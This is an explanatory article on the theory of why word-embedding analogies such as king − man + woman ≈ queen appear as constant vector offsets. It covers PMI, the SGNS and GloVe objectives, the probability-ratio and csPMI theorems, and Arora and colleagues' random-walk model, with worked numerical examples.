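# When relations become constant vector offsets: what the theories of embeddings predict

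## What is a constant vector offset, and what are word embeddings trained to fit?

A word embedding is a vector, in practice a list of a few hundred numbers, that a model assigns to a word. Models learn embeddings from large collections of text, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Long before these models, the linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings.

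Embeddings drew wide attention in 2013, when researchers at Google released word2vec, a fast program for learning them. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever et al., 2013) reported that many relations between words can be captured by adding and subtracting word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result closer to the vector for "Paris" than to that of any other word. The best-known example is king − man + woman ≈ queen.

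The offset between two words is the difference between their embeddings. In the example, the offset from "man" to "woman" nearly equals the offset from "king" to "queen". Rearranging the terms shows that the offset from "man" to "king" also nearly equals the offset from "woman" to "queen". The four embeddings therefore form an approximate parallelogram, with gender along one pair of sides and royalty along the other.

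### Three claims about offsets

*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) treats a relation as a set of ordered word pairs. The gender relation, for example, includes (man, woman), (king, queen), (uncle, aunt) and many more. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) also uses sets of pairs, and defines the special case that theorists study, the linear analogy. A linear analogy holds over a set of pairs if there is a single vector r such that x + r = y for every pair (x, y) in the set, where x and y are the embeddings of the two words. The vector r is the constant offset, with the same direction and length for every pair. A relation need not have a constant offset. For example, the pairs (king, roi) and (queen, reine) belong to the relation of translation from English to French, and the map from the English embeddings to the French ones could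 be a rotation, or something with no simple formula.

Discussions of the parallelogram often fail to distinguish the constant offset from two other claims. The first is that offsets are parallel, meaning that y − x = s·r, where s is a positive number that may differ between pairs. The second is that king − man + woman is nearer to "queen" than to any other candidate word, which is all that most experiments check.

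An exactly constant offset implies both of the others, but the reverse is not true, as a two-dimensional example shows. If "man" is at (1, 0), "woman" at (1, 1) and "king" at (4, 0), then king − man + woman is (4, 1).

- If "queen" sits at (4, 3), the two offsets are exactly parallel, but the royal one is three times as long. The sum misses "queen" by 2 units, and "prince" at (4, 0.5) would win the search.
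- If "queen" sits at (5, 2), her offset from "king" is more than twice too long and points about 27 degrees off. The search still returns "queen" so long as no other candidate lies within 1.4 units of (4, 1). "King" itself does lie within that distance, but experimenters customarily leave the three question words out of the search.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, measured how much the claims differ in practice. They trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and tested it on two standard sets of analogy questions, one of 8,000 grammatical questions and one of 19,544 mixed questions. The nearest-word rule answered 54% and 63% correctly, respectively. A rule that compared only the directions of the offsets answered 9% and 15%. These low scores could occur even if the true offsets point in the same direction, because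 many feminine words lie in roughly the right direction from "king", and direction alone cannot pick out "queen". When the candidates came from a short list of related pairs, the direction rule did better than the nearest-word rule, by 45% to 38%.

Some algebra in the same paper explains why the nearest-word rule is so forgiving. For vectors of length one, it selects the word with the highest value of

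similarity to "king" − similarity to "man" + similarity to "woman".

A word can score well on that sum by being close to "king" and "woman", whatever its offset. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) showed that analogy scores depend on which words lie close together as well as on how consistent the offsets are. Accuracy on analogy questions is therefore indirect evidence about constant offsets, the subject of most of the theorems.

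### Co-occurrence counts and PMI

All of these embeddings start from counts of which words appear near each other. A window of fixed size, say two words on either side, moves through the text, and the word in the middle, w, forms a pair with each of its neighbours, c. Let #(w, c) be the number of times that pair occurs, #(w) the number of pairs with w in the middle, #(c) the number with c as the neighbour, and N the total number of pairs. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so a table with a cell for every possible pair has about 36 billion cells.

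Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are. "The" appears near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would produce:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ] = log [ #(w, c) · N / (#(w) · #(c)) ]

Suppose a small corpus yields a million pairs, and "ice" is the middle word in 1,000 of them. The counts below are invented, and the logarithms are natural. The last column gives a quantity that word2vec fits.

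| Neighbour c | #(c) | Count expected by chance | Count with "ice" | PMI | PMI − log 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 2,000 | 2 | 16 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| fashion | 3,000 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1.61 |
| gas | 4,000 | 4 | 1 | −1.39 | −3.00 |
| sonnet | 500 | 0.5 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

"Solid" appears near "ice" eight times as often as chance predicts, so its PMI is log 8. "Fashion" appears about as often as chance predicts, so its PMI is about zero. The last row shows a pair that never appears in the corpus, which gives it a PMI of minus infinity. Most cells in a real table are like this. A common fix, positive PMI, replaces all negative values with zero. You can then use a word's whole row of the table as its vector, with one coordinate per neighbour and no training. Levy and Goldberg call such vectors explicit.

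### What SGNS and GloVe fit

Word2vec compresses this information into far fewer coordinates. Its skip-gram version gives each word two vectors, an embedding w for when the word stands in the middle of the window and a context vector c for when it appears as a neighbour. After training, users generally keep the embeddings and throw the context vectors away. In the basic formulation the model predicts neighbours with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities:

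P(c | w) = exp(w·c) / Σ exp(w·c′), with the sum over every word c′ in the vocabulary.

That sum is expensive. Mikolov and colleagues had 692,000 words in their vocabulary, and they replaced the softmax with an easier task, negative sampling. For each real pair the program draws k random neighbours, and training adjusts the vectors to tell the real pair from the k fakes. The model's probability that a pair is real is σ(w·c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each real pair contributes to the objective, which training maximizes, the quantity

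log σ(w·c) + k · E[ log σ(−w·c′) ],

where E denotes the average over random neighbours c′. Skip-gram with negative sampling, SGNS for short, is the common form of word2vec. Mikolov and colleagues recommended values of k between 5 and 20 for small corpora and between 2 and 5 for large ones.

The formula gives no hint of what the inner products w·c will come to equal. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, also from 2014, worked it out by collecting every term that involves one particular pair. The pair occurs for real R = #(w, c) times. It also occurs as a fake. The word w stands in the middle #(w) times, each time with k random draws, and each draw produces c with probability #(c)/N, so the expected number of fakes is F = k · #(w) · #(c) / N. Writing x for w·c, the pair's share of the objective is

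ℓ(x) = R log σ(x) + F log σ(−x).

The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), and so

dℓ/dx = R σ(−x) − F σ(x).

Setting this to zero gives σ(x)/σ(−x) = R/F. The left side simplifies to e^x. Taking logarithms,

w·c = log(R/F) = log [ #(w, c) · N / (#(w) · #(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k.

The second derivative is negative everywhere, so this is the maximum. In the invented corpus, with k = 5, "ice" appears with "solid" in training 16 times as a real pair and about 10 times as a fake. The best estimate of the odds that the pair is real is therefore 1.6 to 1, and log 1.6 is the 0.47 in the table. SGNS thus implicitly factorizes a matrix. It approximates the table of shifted PMI values by the product of two much narrower tables, one of embeddings and one of context vectors.

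The derivation's first and most demanding condition is that each inner product can take its own best value independently of the others, which requires enough dimensions to fit every pair. Real embeddings have a few hundred dimensions for a vocabulary of many thousands, so they have a reconstruction error, a gap between the inner products and the statistics they should reproduce. Levy and Goldberg measured how far trained SGNS vectors fell short of the best possible value of the objective. With one negative sample per pair, the shortfall was 31% at 100 dimensions and 7% at 1,000; with 15 negative samples, it was 8% and 6%. Pairs with large R and F weigh more in the objective, so SGNS fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones.

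The second condition is that the random neighbours are drawn in proportion to the words' frequencies in the corpus. The published word2vec algorithm instead draws them in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4. With that rule, the derivation adds to PMI − log k a term that depends only on the neighbour c. For a given neighbour, that term and log k are the same for every middle word, so both cancel when one subtracts two middle words' inner products with that neighbour. Allen and Hospedales regard the log k shift as an artefact, since the experimenter chooses k and it reflects nothing about the words. If a pair's count is zero, then R = 0 and the objective keeps rising as x falls, so no finite inner product is optimal.

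GloVe reaches a similar place by a more direct route. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, fit the logarithms of the counts by weighted least squares. Training minimizes

Σ f(#(w, c)) · ( w·c + b(w) + b(c) − log #(w, c) )²

over all pairs, where b(w) and b(c) are adjustable constants, one for each word in each role. The weight f grows as (#(w, c)/100)^(3/4) until the count reaches 100 and stays at 1 beyond that. It is zero for a count of zero, which removes the infinite logarithms. If the fit is perfect, w·c = log #(w, c) − b(w) − b(c). PMI is also log #(w, c) minus a term for each word, plus a constant, so GloVe fits PMI whenever its constants settle at the log frequencies. They need not settle there. Allen and Hospedales point out that this freedom gives GloVe a potentially wider range of solutions than word2vec, and they conjecture that it weakens the parallelograms. GloVe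 is still in use: Stanford NLP distributes a set of vectors from 2024.

SGNS at its optimum and GloVe are both log-linear models, meaning that the log of a probability or of a probability ratio is an inner product of vectors, up to added constants. So is the last step of a modern language model. Such a model turns the text so far into a vector h and scores each possible next token t, a word or a piece of one, by the inner product of h with that token's unembedding vector u(t). A softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

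P(t | text) = exp(h·u(t)) / Σ exp(h·u(s)), with the sum over all tokens s.

Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the sum, and taking the log gives log [ P(t | text) / P(s | text) ] = h·(u(t) − u(s)). For any given text, the offset between the two unembedding vectors therefore determines how much more probable one token is than the other. This is the skip-gram softmax, except that h is computed by a deep network from all the preceding text instead of being the embedding of a single word. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) accordingly discusses word2vec and the PMI factorization as earlier work on the same kind of problem. The probabilities don't determine angles and lengths in this space, since compensating linear changes to h and u leave every probability unchanged.

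### Where could a constant offset come from?

None of these objectives includes analogies. SGNS and GloVe add up terms for single pairs of neighbouring words, and no term compares (man, woman) with (king, queen). The Levy and Goldberg result does not supply the comparison either, because it fixes products between embeddings and context vectors, while the parallelogram concerns embeddings alone. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) argue in *RAND-WALK* that, since training does not involve analogies, better generalization gives no reason to expect better performance on them. They were responding to practitioners who had used the better generalization of small models to explain why low-dimensional vectors solve analogies better. If offsets come out equal anyway, the cause has to lie in the statistics of text, in the logarithm, in the limited number of dimensions or in the training process.

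The case for the statistics is the strongest. On the two question sets above, Levy and Goldberg's explicit vectors, which are neither trained nor compressed, scored 29% and 45% with the nearest-word rule. With a rule that multiplies similarities instead of adding them, they scored 57% and 68%, compared with 59% and 67% for word2vec. Most of what the test detects was therefore already in the co-occurrence table. The analogies also don't depend on the paired words appearing together. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) cites the finding that analogies persist even when experimenters delete the co-occurrences of the pairs themselves, such as "king" with "queen".

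Korchinski and colleagues also used Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words to compare vectors built from the ratio P(w, c)/(P(w)P(c)) with vectors built from its logarithm. The logarithm gave better accuracy on analogies. With it, accuracy rose as they added dimensions and then levelled off, which seems to conflict with the older observation that compression helps.

Training also makes some difference. Levy and Goldberg factorized a positive version of the shifted PMI table with singular value decomposition, a standard method that weights all cells equally. Their best score with this method on the grammatical questions was 45%, against 63% for SGNS, and they suspected that the gap came from the extra weight SGNS gives to frequent pairs. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) exactly solves the training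 of a close approximation to word2vec. The vectors acquire one linear subspace after another, and their final values depend only on the corpus statistics and the training settings. In that approximation, at least, training determines which parts of the statistics enter the vectors and in what order, and any regularity specific to "king" and "queen" must already be in the counts.

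## Why do equal probability ratios give equal offsets?

The probability p(c|w) is the share of a word w's neighbours that are the word c. Pennington and colleagues built GloVe around ratios of these probabilities. In a corpus of 6 billion words, they found that "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam". For "gas", the ratio was 0.085. The ratio was close to one for "water" (1.36), which is related to both words, and for "fashion" (0.96), which is related to neither. A ratio far from one therefore indicates a neighbour that distinguishes "ice" from "steam".

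They then looked for a formula that would produce these ratios from the vectors. They made it depend only on the offset between the two embeddings, because subtraction seemed to them the most natural way to compare vectors, and took the inner product of that offset with the context vector. They also required that embeddings and context vectors be interchangeable. This led them to the exponential function, which makes the inner product equal to the log of a probability ratio. The formula relates each offset to a list of ratios, but it does not make any two offsets equal.

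For that, one has to compare two pairs of words. Ethayarajh and colleagues credit Pennington's group with the conjecture that "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman" when, for every word c in the vocabulary,

p(c|king) / p(c|queen) = p(c|man) / p(c|woman).

Equal probability ratios mean that replacing "king" with "queen" changes the probability of each neighbouring word by the same factor as replacing "man" with "woman". The factor can differ from one neighbouring word to another. It would be large for "she", small for "he" and about one for "Tuesday".

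### The proof

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that this condition is equivalent to equal offsets under two assumptions: SGNS reproduces the shifted PMI table exactly, and the context vectors span the embedding space. The proof takes a few lines. PMI compares p(c|w) with the overall frequency of c:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(c|w) / p(c) ].

Subtracting the value for "queen" from the value for "king" removes p(c):

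PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [ p(c|king) / p(c|queen) ].

If the factorization is exact, then w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k for every word and neighbour. The log k cancels in the subtraction too, so

c · (king − queen) = log [ p(c|king) / p(c|queen) ].

The same holds for "man" and "woman". Let δ be the difference between the two offsets, δ = (king − queen) − (man − woman). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

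c · δ = log [ p(c|king) / p(c|queen) ] − log [ p(c|man) / p(c|woman) ].

If the ratios are equal for every c, the right side is always zero, so δ is perpendicular to every context vector. Because the context vectors span the space, δ is a linear combination of them and is therefore perpendicular to itself. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to itself, so δ is zero and the offsets are equal. Conversely, if δ is zero, the left side is zero for every c, so the ratios are equal. The argument extends to a whole relation by taking its pairs two at a time.

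If the context vectors did not span the space, one could add to "queen" a vector perpendicular to all of them without changing any inner product, and therefore without changing the training objective. The parallelogram could then fail even though the ratios were equal. Spanning is a mild assumption when there are many thousands of context vectors in a few hundred dimensions, but assuming an exact fit to PMI is much stronger. Arora and colleagues note that the error in fitting PMI appears larger than the gap between the best answer to an analogy question and the runner-up, so in principle the error could make the search fail completely.

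For GloVe the proof needs one more condition. The same subtraction leaves a term that depends on the four words' log frequencies and their adjustable constants b(w), but not on c. Equal ratios give equal offsets only if this term is zero, which it is when each constant equals its word's log frequency.

### A worked example

The invented figures below show how often each of four neighbours appears per million neighbours of a word. The second column gives the rate across the whole corpus.

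| Neighbour | All words | king | queen | man | woman | king/queen | man/woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| she | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| throne | 100 | 400 | 400 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| bread | 100 | 25 | 25 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 |

The ratios in the last two columns agree in every row, even though "he" is twice as common near "king" as near "man" and "throne" is eight times as common.

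Two dimensions are enough to fit this table exactly. Let the context vectors be (1, 0) for "he", (−1, 0) for "she", (0, 1) for "throne" and (0, −1) for "bread", and leave out log k, which cancels anyway. "King" appears with "he" four times as often as chance predicts, and the same is true of "throne", so both its coordinates are log 4, or 1.39. Working out the others in the same way gives

- king = (1.39, 1.39) and queen = (0, 1.39)
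- man = (0.69, −0.69) and woman = (−0.69, −0.69).

Both offsets, king − queen and man − woman, are (1.39, 0).

If "throne" now appears near "queen" only 200 times per million, and "bread" 50 times, "queen" moves to (0, 0.69) and king − queen becomes (1.39, 0.69). The offset's new second coordinate is log 2 because the ratio for "throne" is now 2 in one pair and 1 in the other. Every disagreement between ratios appears in the vectors as the inner product of δ with one context vector.

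The table also shows why the context vectors need to span the space. If "he" and "she" were the only neighbours, both context vectors would lie on the horizontal axis, so they would fix each word's first coordinate but not its second.

### Why should text have equal ratios?

The theorem shows that a statement about vectors is equivalent to a statement about text, but it gives no reason to expect the statement about text to be true. For Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary, the condition amounts to 189,533 equations for each pair of word pairs. Some must fail. For example, "bee" is far more common near "queen" than near "king", and nothing suggests a matching difference between "woman" and "man".

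The condition is more plausible for grammatical relations. Levy and Goldberg remark that "will" comes before "walk" and never before "walking", while forms of "be" come before "walking" and never before "walk". The same presumably holds for "read" and "reading", and for almost any other verb. Even here the condition is problematic, because "never" means a count of zero, and a ratio with zero in it is zero, infinite or undefined.

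The ratio theorem holds for any corpus, even one in which no two ratios are equal, so it doesn't explain why ratios agree in real text. An explanation would have to show why changing a word from male to female multiplies the probability of "she" by about the same factor for royalty as for everyone else. Korchinski and colleagues offer one in a model of text where each attribute of a word contributes separately to the log of the co-occurrence probability.

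### Offsets in raw PMI vectors

The argument also works without trained embeddings. Allen and Hospedales observe that a PMI table has a trivial exact factorization in which each word's embedding is its own row of the table and each context vector has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. These context vectors span the space, so the ratio theorem applies with no reconstruction error. The offset between the rows for "king" and "queen" is the list of log ratios, one for each neighbour. If the ratios in text are approximately equal, the offsets between raw PMI vectors should be too.

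Levy and Goldberg's explicit vectors come close to a test of this, but they differ from plain PMI rows in two ways. First, each neighbour has a separate coordinate for each of four positions around the word, so there are about four times as many coordinates. Second, the vectors use positive PMI, which replaces negative values with zero and can break a parallelogram. In the worked example, "he" has a PMI of 0.69 with "man" and −0.69 with "woman", a gap of log 4. Setting the negative value to zero halves this gap, but the gap between "king" and "queen" stays at log 4 because neither value was negative. The theorem therefore covers these vectors only in part.

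Explicit vectors still showed offsets. Levy and Goldberg's direction rule, applied to a short list of related pairs, scored 45.2% with explicit vectors, about the same as with word2vec. With the whole vocabulary as candidates, it scored only 0.75% on the mixed questions, far below its already low score with word2vec.

With the rule that multiplies similarities, explicit vectors did better than word2vec on capitals of common countries (99.4% to 90.5%) and capitals of the world (92.7% to 77.6%). Word2vec did better on gender pairs such as "king" and "queen" (76.5% to 60.1%) and on past tenses (65.8% to 48.9%). Part of its lead on past tenses has little to do with offsets, because very common words often come up as wrong answers in the explicit space. The words "who" and "and" accounted for 23.4% of the explicit vectors' mistakes on that relation.

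### One number for each pair

The ratio condition requires a comparison for every word in the vocabulary. The main theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly uses how often the words of the analogy occur near each other. It relies on a quantity they call co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y).

Here p(x, y) is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of neighbours is x and y. Expanding the definition gives a more intuitive form,

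csPMI(x, y) = log [ p(x|y) · p(y|x) ].

csPMI measures how well two words predict each other, and its highest possible value is zero. If one in 100 neighbours of "France" is "Paris" and one in 50 neighbours of "Paris" is "France", the pair's csPMI is log(1/5,000), or about −8.5.

The link to geometry comes from the squared distance between two embeddings,

‖x − y‖² = x·x + y·y − 2 x·y.

SGNS fixes the products of embeddings with context vectors, but this formula has products of embeddings with embeddings. Suppose, then, that each word's context vector is its embedding multiplied by some positive number λ, the same for all words. Each product x·y then equals (PMI(x, y) − log k)/λ. The log k terms cancel, and

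λ‖x − y‖² = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2 PMI(x, y).

The terms PMI(x, x) and PMI(y, y) concern how often a word appears near another copy of itself. Writing out all three PMI values and collecting terms gives

λ‖x − y‖² = log [ p(x|x) · p(y|y) ] − csPMI(x, y).

If the first term on the right is the same number α for all pairs, squared distance decreases linearly as csPMI increases, so words that predict each other well are close together.

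In a parallelogram, opposite sides have equal length, and the formula turns equal lengths into equal values of csPMI. According to the theorem, a relation has a constant offset if and only if all its pairs (x, y) have the same csPMI and, for any two of its pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂),

- csPMI(x₁, x₂) = csPMI(y₁, y₂), and
- the four embeddings lie in one plane.

In the running example, "man" and "woman" must have the same csPMI as "king" and "queen", and "man" and "king" must have the same csPMI as "woman" and "queen". To check the last condition, one subtracts one word's row in the PMI table from the other three words' rows. The three resulting rows must be linearly dependent. This check again involves every neighbour in the vocabulary, so the theorem does not entirely remove the need for the long comparison.

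### Equal sides do not make a parallelogram

Allen and Hospedales objected to the 2018 preprint that, in more than two dimensions, a figure can have equal opposite sides without being a parallelogram. For example, folding a paper rectangle partway along a diagonal leaves the lengths of its four edges unchanged, but opposite edges are no longer parallel. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so four points in them can form a partly folded figure like this. The theorem's third condition rules out these figures by requiring the four points to lie in one plane.

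The theorem does not rule out a parallelogram folded flat along a diagonal. If "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (1, 1) and "king" at (3, 1), then "queen" must be at (4, 2) to complete the parallelogram. But the point (4, 0) lies in the same plane and is the same distance as (4, 2) from both "king" and "woman". With "queen" at (4, 0), all the conditions on lengths and planes still hold, but the offset from "man" to "woman" is (1, 1) and the offset from "king" to "queen" is (1, −1), at a right angle to it. The theorem's conditions are therefore necessary for a constant offset but not sufficient.

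Including the diagonals fixes this. In any number of dimensions, the squared length of δ, the difference between the two offsets, equals the sum of the squares of the four sides minus the sum of the squares of the two diagonals. Here the first sum is 2 + 2 + 10 + 10 = 24 and the second is 16 + 4 = 20, so δ has squared length 4 and length 2. The offsets are equal exactly when the two sums are equal, and no separate condition about planes is needed.

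### How restrictive are the assumptions?

Ethayarajh and colleagues published the theorem in July 2019. They later revised the paper, stating assumptions the proofs need and reworking the lemma that connects embeddings to context vectors. The experiments stayed the same.

The reworked lemma starts from a symmetric table, one in which x appears near y as often as y appears near x. (Word2vec's 3/4-power rule for random neighbours makes the table slightly asymmetric.) With a symmetric table, equal offsets among the embeddings imply equal offsets among the context vectors, and vice versa. This step requires only exact factorization and vectors that span the space. To reach distances, the revision also assumes that the context vectors have the same shape as the embeddings, up to an overall scale. Symmetry then allows each axis either to keep its direction or to flip, and the revision assumes that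 none flips, which makes the context vectors a scaled copy of the embeddings. The revision describes these conditions as idealized and presents the theorem as a description of the case where they hold.

Real corpora do not meet the theorem's conditions. If context vectors were a scaled copy of embeddings, the PMI table would have to be positive semi-definite, which here means that no squared distance computed from it can be negative. Allen and Hospedales note that the PMI tables of typical corpora are not positive semi-definite. A squared distance comes out negative when two words predict each other better than each predicts itself, as "Los" and "Angeles" do. With a window of two words on either side, each makes up about a quarter of the other's neighbours, so their csPMI is about log(1/16), or −2.8. If each word makes up one in a thousand of its own neighbours, α is log(1/1,000,000), or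 −13.8. The formula then gives λ‖x − y‖² = −11, which is impossible.

The second assumption is that p(w|w), the rate at which a word appears near itself, is about the same for all words. Ethayarajh and colleagues support it with a correlation of 0.825 between p(w) and p(w, w) in Wikipedia, excluding words that never appear near themselves. This is weak support. Word frequencies range over several orders of magnitude, so p(w, w) can rise with p(w) even if their ratio varies a great deal. If the ratio for one word in a pair is ten times the usual value, α changes by 2.3. An error of that size would matter, because the standard deviation of csPMI within the relations they tested was between 0.6 and 2.0.

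The ratio theorem needs neither assumption. It still requires exact factorization, but it never uses distances between embeddings.

### The test on Wikipedia

Given the assumptions, we would not expect csPMI to predict distances perfectly. Ethayarajh and colleagues sampled word pairs at random from Wikipedia, trained SGNS on the same text, and compared the squared distances with −csPMI. The correlation was 0.502, or 0.514 after they scaled all the embeddings to length one, which they call moderately strong. At that level, csPMI accounts for about a quarter of the variation in squared distance. It would account for all of the variation if the formula held exactly.

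They also tested the theorem's first condition, that all pairs in a relation have the same csPMI. For each of the 14 relations in the mixed question set, they computed the variance of csPMI across the pairs and the proportion of analogy questions that vector arithmetic answered correctly when the candidates were the 100,000 most frequent words. Some of the results follow.

| Relation | Variance of csPMI | Median co-occurrences per pair | Accuracy |
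|---|---|---|---|
| capitals of common countries | 0.345 | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| plural nouns | 0.590 | 342.5 | 87.7% |
| past tense | 1.022 | 444 | 65.1% |
| adjective to adverb | 1.991 | 46 | 50.0% |
| family (gender) | 2.897 | 1,855 | 83.6% |
| opposites | 3.003 | 49 | 55.4% |
| currency | 4.008 | 19 | 9.2% |

Across all 14 relations, the correlation between accuracy and variance in csPMI was −0.70. Accuracy tended to be higher for relations whose pairs had similar csPMI values, as the theorem predicts. Similar relations also had similar mean csPMI values. The means were −9.3 and −9.8 for the two sets of capitals, and between −14.5 and −14.8 for three relations between verb forms, which should have longer offsets according to the formula. Mean PMI did not group the relations this way.

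However, a good part of the correlation depends on one relation, currency. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.57. Accuracy also tends to be higher for relations whose pairs are common. Its correlation with the logarithm of the median number of co-occurrences is 0.75, slightly stronger than its correlation with the variance of csPMI. Fourteen relations are too few to separate the two explanations. The gender relation fits the frequency explanation better, since its csPMI values vary widely but its pairs are common and its accuracy is high. Accuracy is also only indirect evidence of equal offsets.

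Ethayarajh and colleagues give two reasons for the failure on currencies, both due to the rarity of the pairs. First, SGNS fits rare pairs less closely. In their own embeddings, the gap between inner products and shifted PMI was centred near zero and varied more for rare pairs. Second, a small change in the count of a rare pair changes its csPMI a lot. The log of the count enters csPMI twice, so ten fewer co-occurrences lower the value by 1.5 for a pair with 19 of them, but by only 0.006 for a pair with 3,436. Ethayarajh and colleagues also name words with several senses as a general cause of failure.

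Reconstruction error is probably not the main cause. Levy and Goldberg's explicit vectors have none, yet they answered only 10.5% of the currency questions, against 14.6% for word2vec. Random variation in small counts doesn't seem to be enough either. If co-occurrences were independent events, a pair with about 19 of them would have a csPMI variance of roughly 4/19, or 0.2. The variance from random counts must be higher than that, because half the pairs are rarer and words in real text come in bursts, but the measured variance was 4.0. Much of the spread probably reflects real differences between currencies. "Dollar" appears in text about dozens of countries and predicts none of them well, while "forint" appears mostly in text about Hungary.

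## How can offsets survive compression into a few hundred dimensions?

The ratio theorem requires embeddings that reproduce the PMI table exactly, but real embeddings are far from exact. Arora and colleagues trained embeddings on about 3 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 68,430 words. When they fitted inner products directly to PMI, the average error was 17%, weighted toward frequent pairs. Testing a candidate answer to an analogy involves several such errors, because the squared length of king − man − queen + woman includes six inner products, each with its own error. The gap between the right answer and the runner-up is typically smaller than the error, yet the search often finds the right answer.

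Arora and colleagues propose a model of text in which a few hundred dimensions are enough to fit PMI approximately. They then argue that the remaining errors mostly cancel when one computes an offset.

### Text as a slowly moving topic

In the model, a text has a topic at every moment, represented by a vector c of length one in d dimensions. Each word has a single vector w, with no separate context vector, and the next word is w with probability

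P(w | c) = exp(c·w) / Z(c), where Z(c) = Σ exp(c·w′), with the sum over the whole vocabulary.

The normalizer Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to one. The model does not use word order. After each word the topic takes a small random step, so neighbouring words come from almost the same topic. Over a long text, the topic points in every direction equally often.

The model also assumes isotropy, meaning that the word vectors have no preferred direction. Each vector is drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution that is the same in every direction, then scaled by a random factor. The lengths have to vary because some words are far more common than others.

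The probability that w and w′ appear next to each other is an average over all topics c and the topics c′ that follow them:

p(w, w′) = E[ exp(c·w)/Z(c) · exp(c′·w′)/Z(c′) ].

The normalizers would usually make this average very hard to compute. Isotropy solves the problem. If the cloud of words looks the same from every side, Z(c) has the same expected value for every topic, and in a sum of tens of thousands of terms the chance variation is small. Arora and colleagues prove that, for almost all topics, Z(c) differs from a constant Z by a fraction of about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of words in the vocabulary. Because the topic moves slowly, c can also replace c′ at little cost. This leaves

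p(w, w′) ≈ (1/Z²) · E[ exp(c·(w + w′)) ].

Since c is equally likely to point in any direction, its inner product with a fixed vector u is close to a normal random variable with mean zero and variance ‖u‖²/d. For a normal variable X with mean zero and variance σ², the average of e^X is e^(σ²/2). Setting u = w + w′, and repeating the calculation for a single word, gives

log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖w + w′‖²/2d − 2 log Z

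log p(w) ≈ ‖w‖²/2d − log Z.

PMI is the first quantity minus the second for each of the two words. The log Z terms cancel, as do the squared lengths, and only the cross term remains:

PMI(w, w′) ≈ w·w′/d.

Levy and Goldberg derived a similar formula by letting the inner product of each pair of words vary independently. In Arora and colleagues' model, the formula holds with few dimensions because the model assumes that text comes from a low-dimensional process. The formula is approximate, and its relative error is larger for PMI than for log p(w, w′), because PMI is a small difference between large numbers. If log p(w, w′) is −18 and PMI is 2, an error of 0.4 is about 2% of log p(w, w′) but 20% of PMI. When Arora and colleagues trained embeddings on the formula for log p(w, w′), the average error was 5%, compared with 17% for PMI.

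The formula for log p(w) predicts that frequent words have longer vectors. In the embeddings trained this way, squared length correlated with log frequency at 0.75, but the correlation was much weaker in word2vec and GloVe. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) points out that the formula gives the longest vectors to the least informative words. The csPMI derivation of Ethayarajh and colleagues predicts the opposite, that rare words have longer vectors, so the two accounts cannot both describe the same embeddings.

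### Offsets as the solution of a regression

So far the model says nothing about relations. Vectors drawn independently at random would not place "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" at the corners of a parallelogram. Arora and colleagues bring relations in by assuming a noisy version of the ratio condition. For every pair (a, b) in a relation and every neighbour x,

log [ p(x|a) / p(x|b) ] = r(x) + noise,

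where r(x) is the same for all pairs in the relation. The ratio condition is therefore an input to this argument, just as it was for the ratio theorem. What the argument adds is a reason why the noise, which may be large, has little effect on the offsets.

According to the PMI formula, the left side is x·(a − b)/d plus an error of fit. Each neighbour therefore supplies one linear equation for the offset:

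x·(a − b) = d·r(x) + noise.

With 68,430 neighbours and 300 dimensions, there are 68,430 equations for 300 unknowns, and solving them is an ordinary linear regression. In the simplest case, there is one dimension and every neighbour's vector is +1 or −1. Each equation is then a noisy measurement of the same number, and averaging n independent measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √n. With d unknowns, there are only n/d equations per unknown, so the noise falls by a factor of √(n/d).

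Arora and colleagues' theorem states this in general form. Relative to the signal, the noise in the offset is smaller than the noise in the equations by a factor of about √(d/n). For d = 300 and n = 68,430,

√(300/68,430) ≈ 0.066.

Noise as large as the signal would shrink to about 7% of the signal's size. With 3,000 dimensions it would shrink to 21%, and with one dimension for each word it would not shrink. On this account, low-dimensional embeddings solve analogies better because they remove more of the noise.

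The theorem has three conditions. One is that no word vector is extremely long. Another is that the smallest singular value of the table of word vectors is not far below the average. The singular values measure how widely the vectors spread along each of d perpendicular axes. If the vectors hardly spread along some axis, the equations barely constrain the offset's component there, and noise distorts it. In Arora and colleagues' embeddings, the smallest singular value was 11, against a quadratic mean of 34.3, so along the worst axis the noise could be three times larger and the factor about 0.2.

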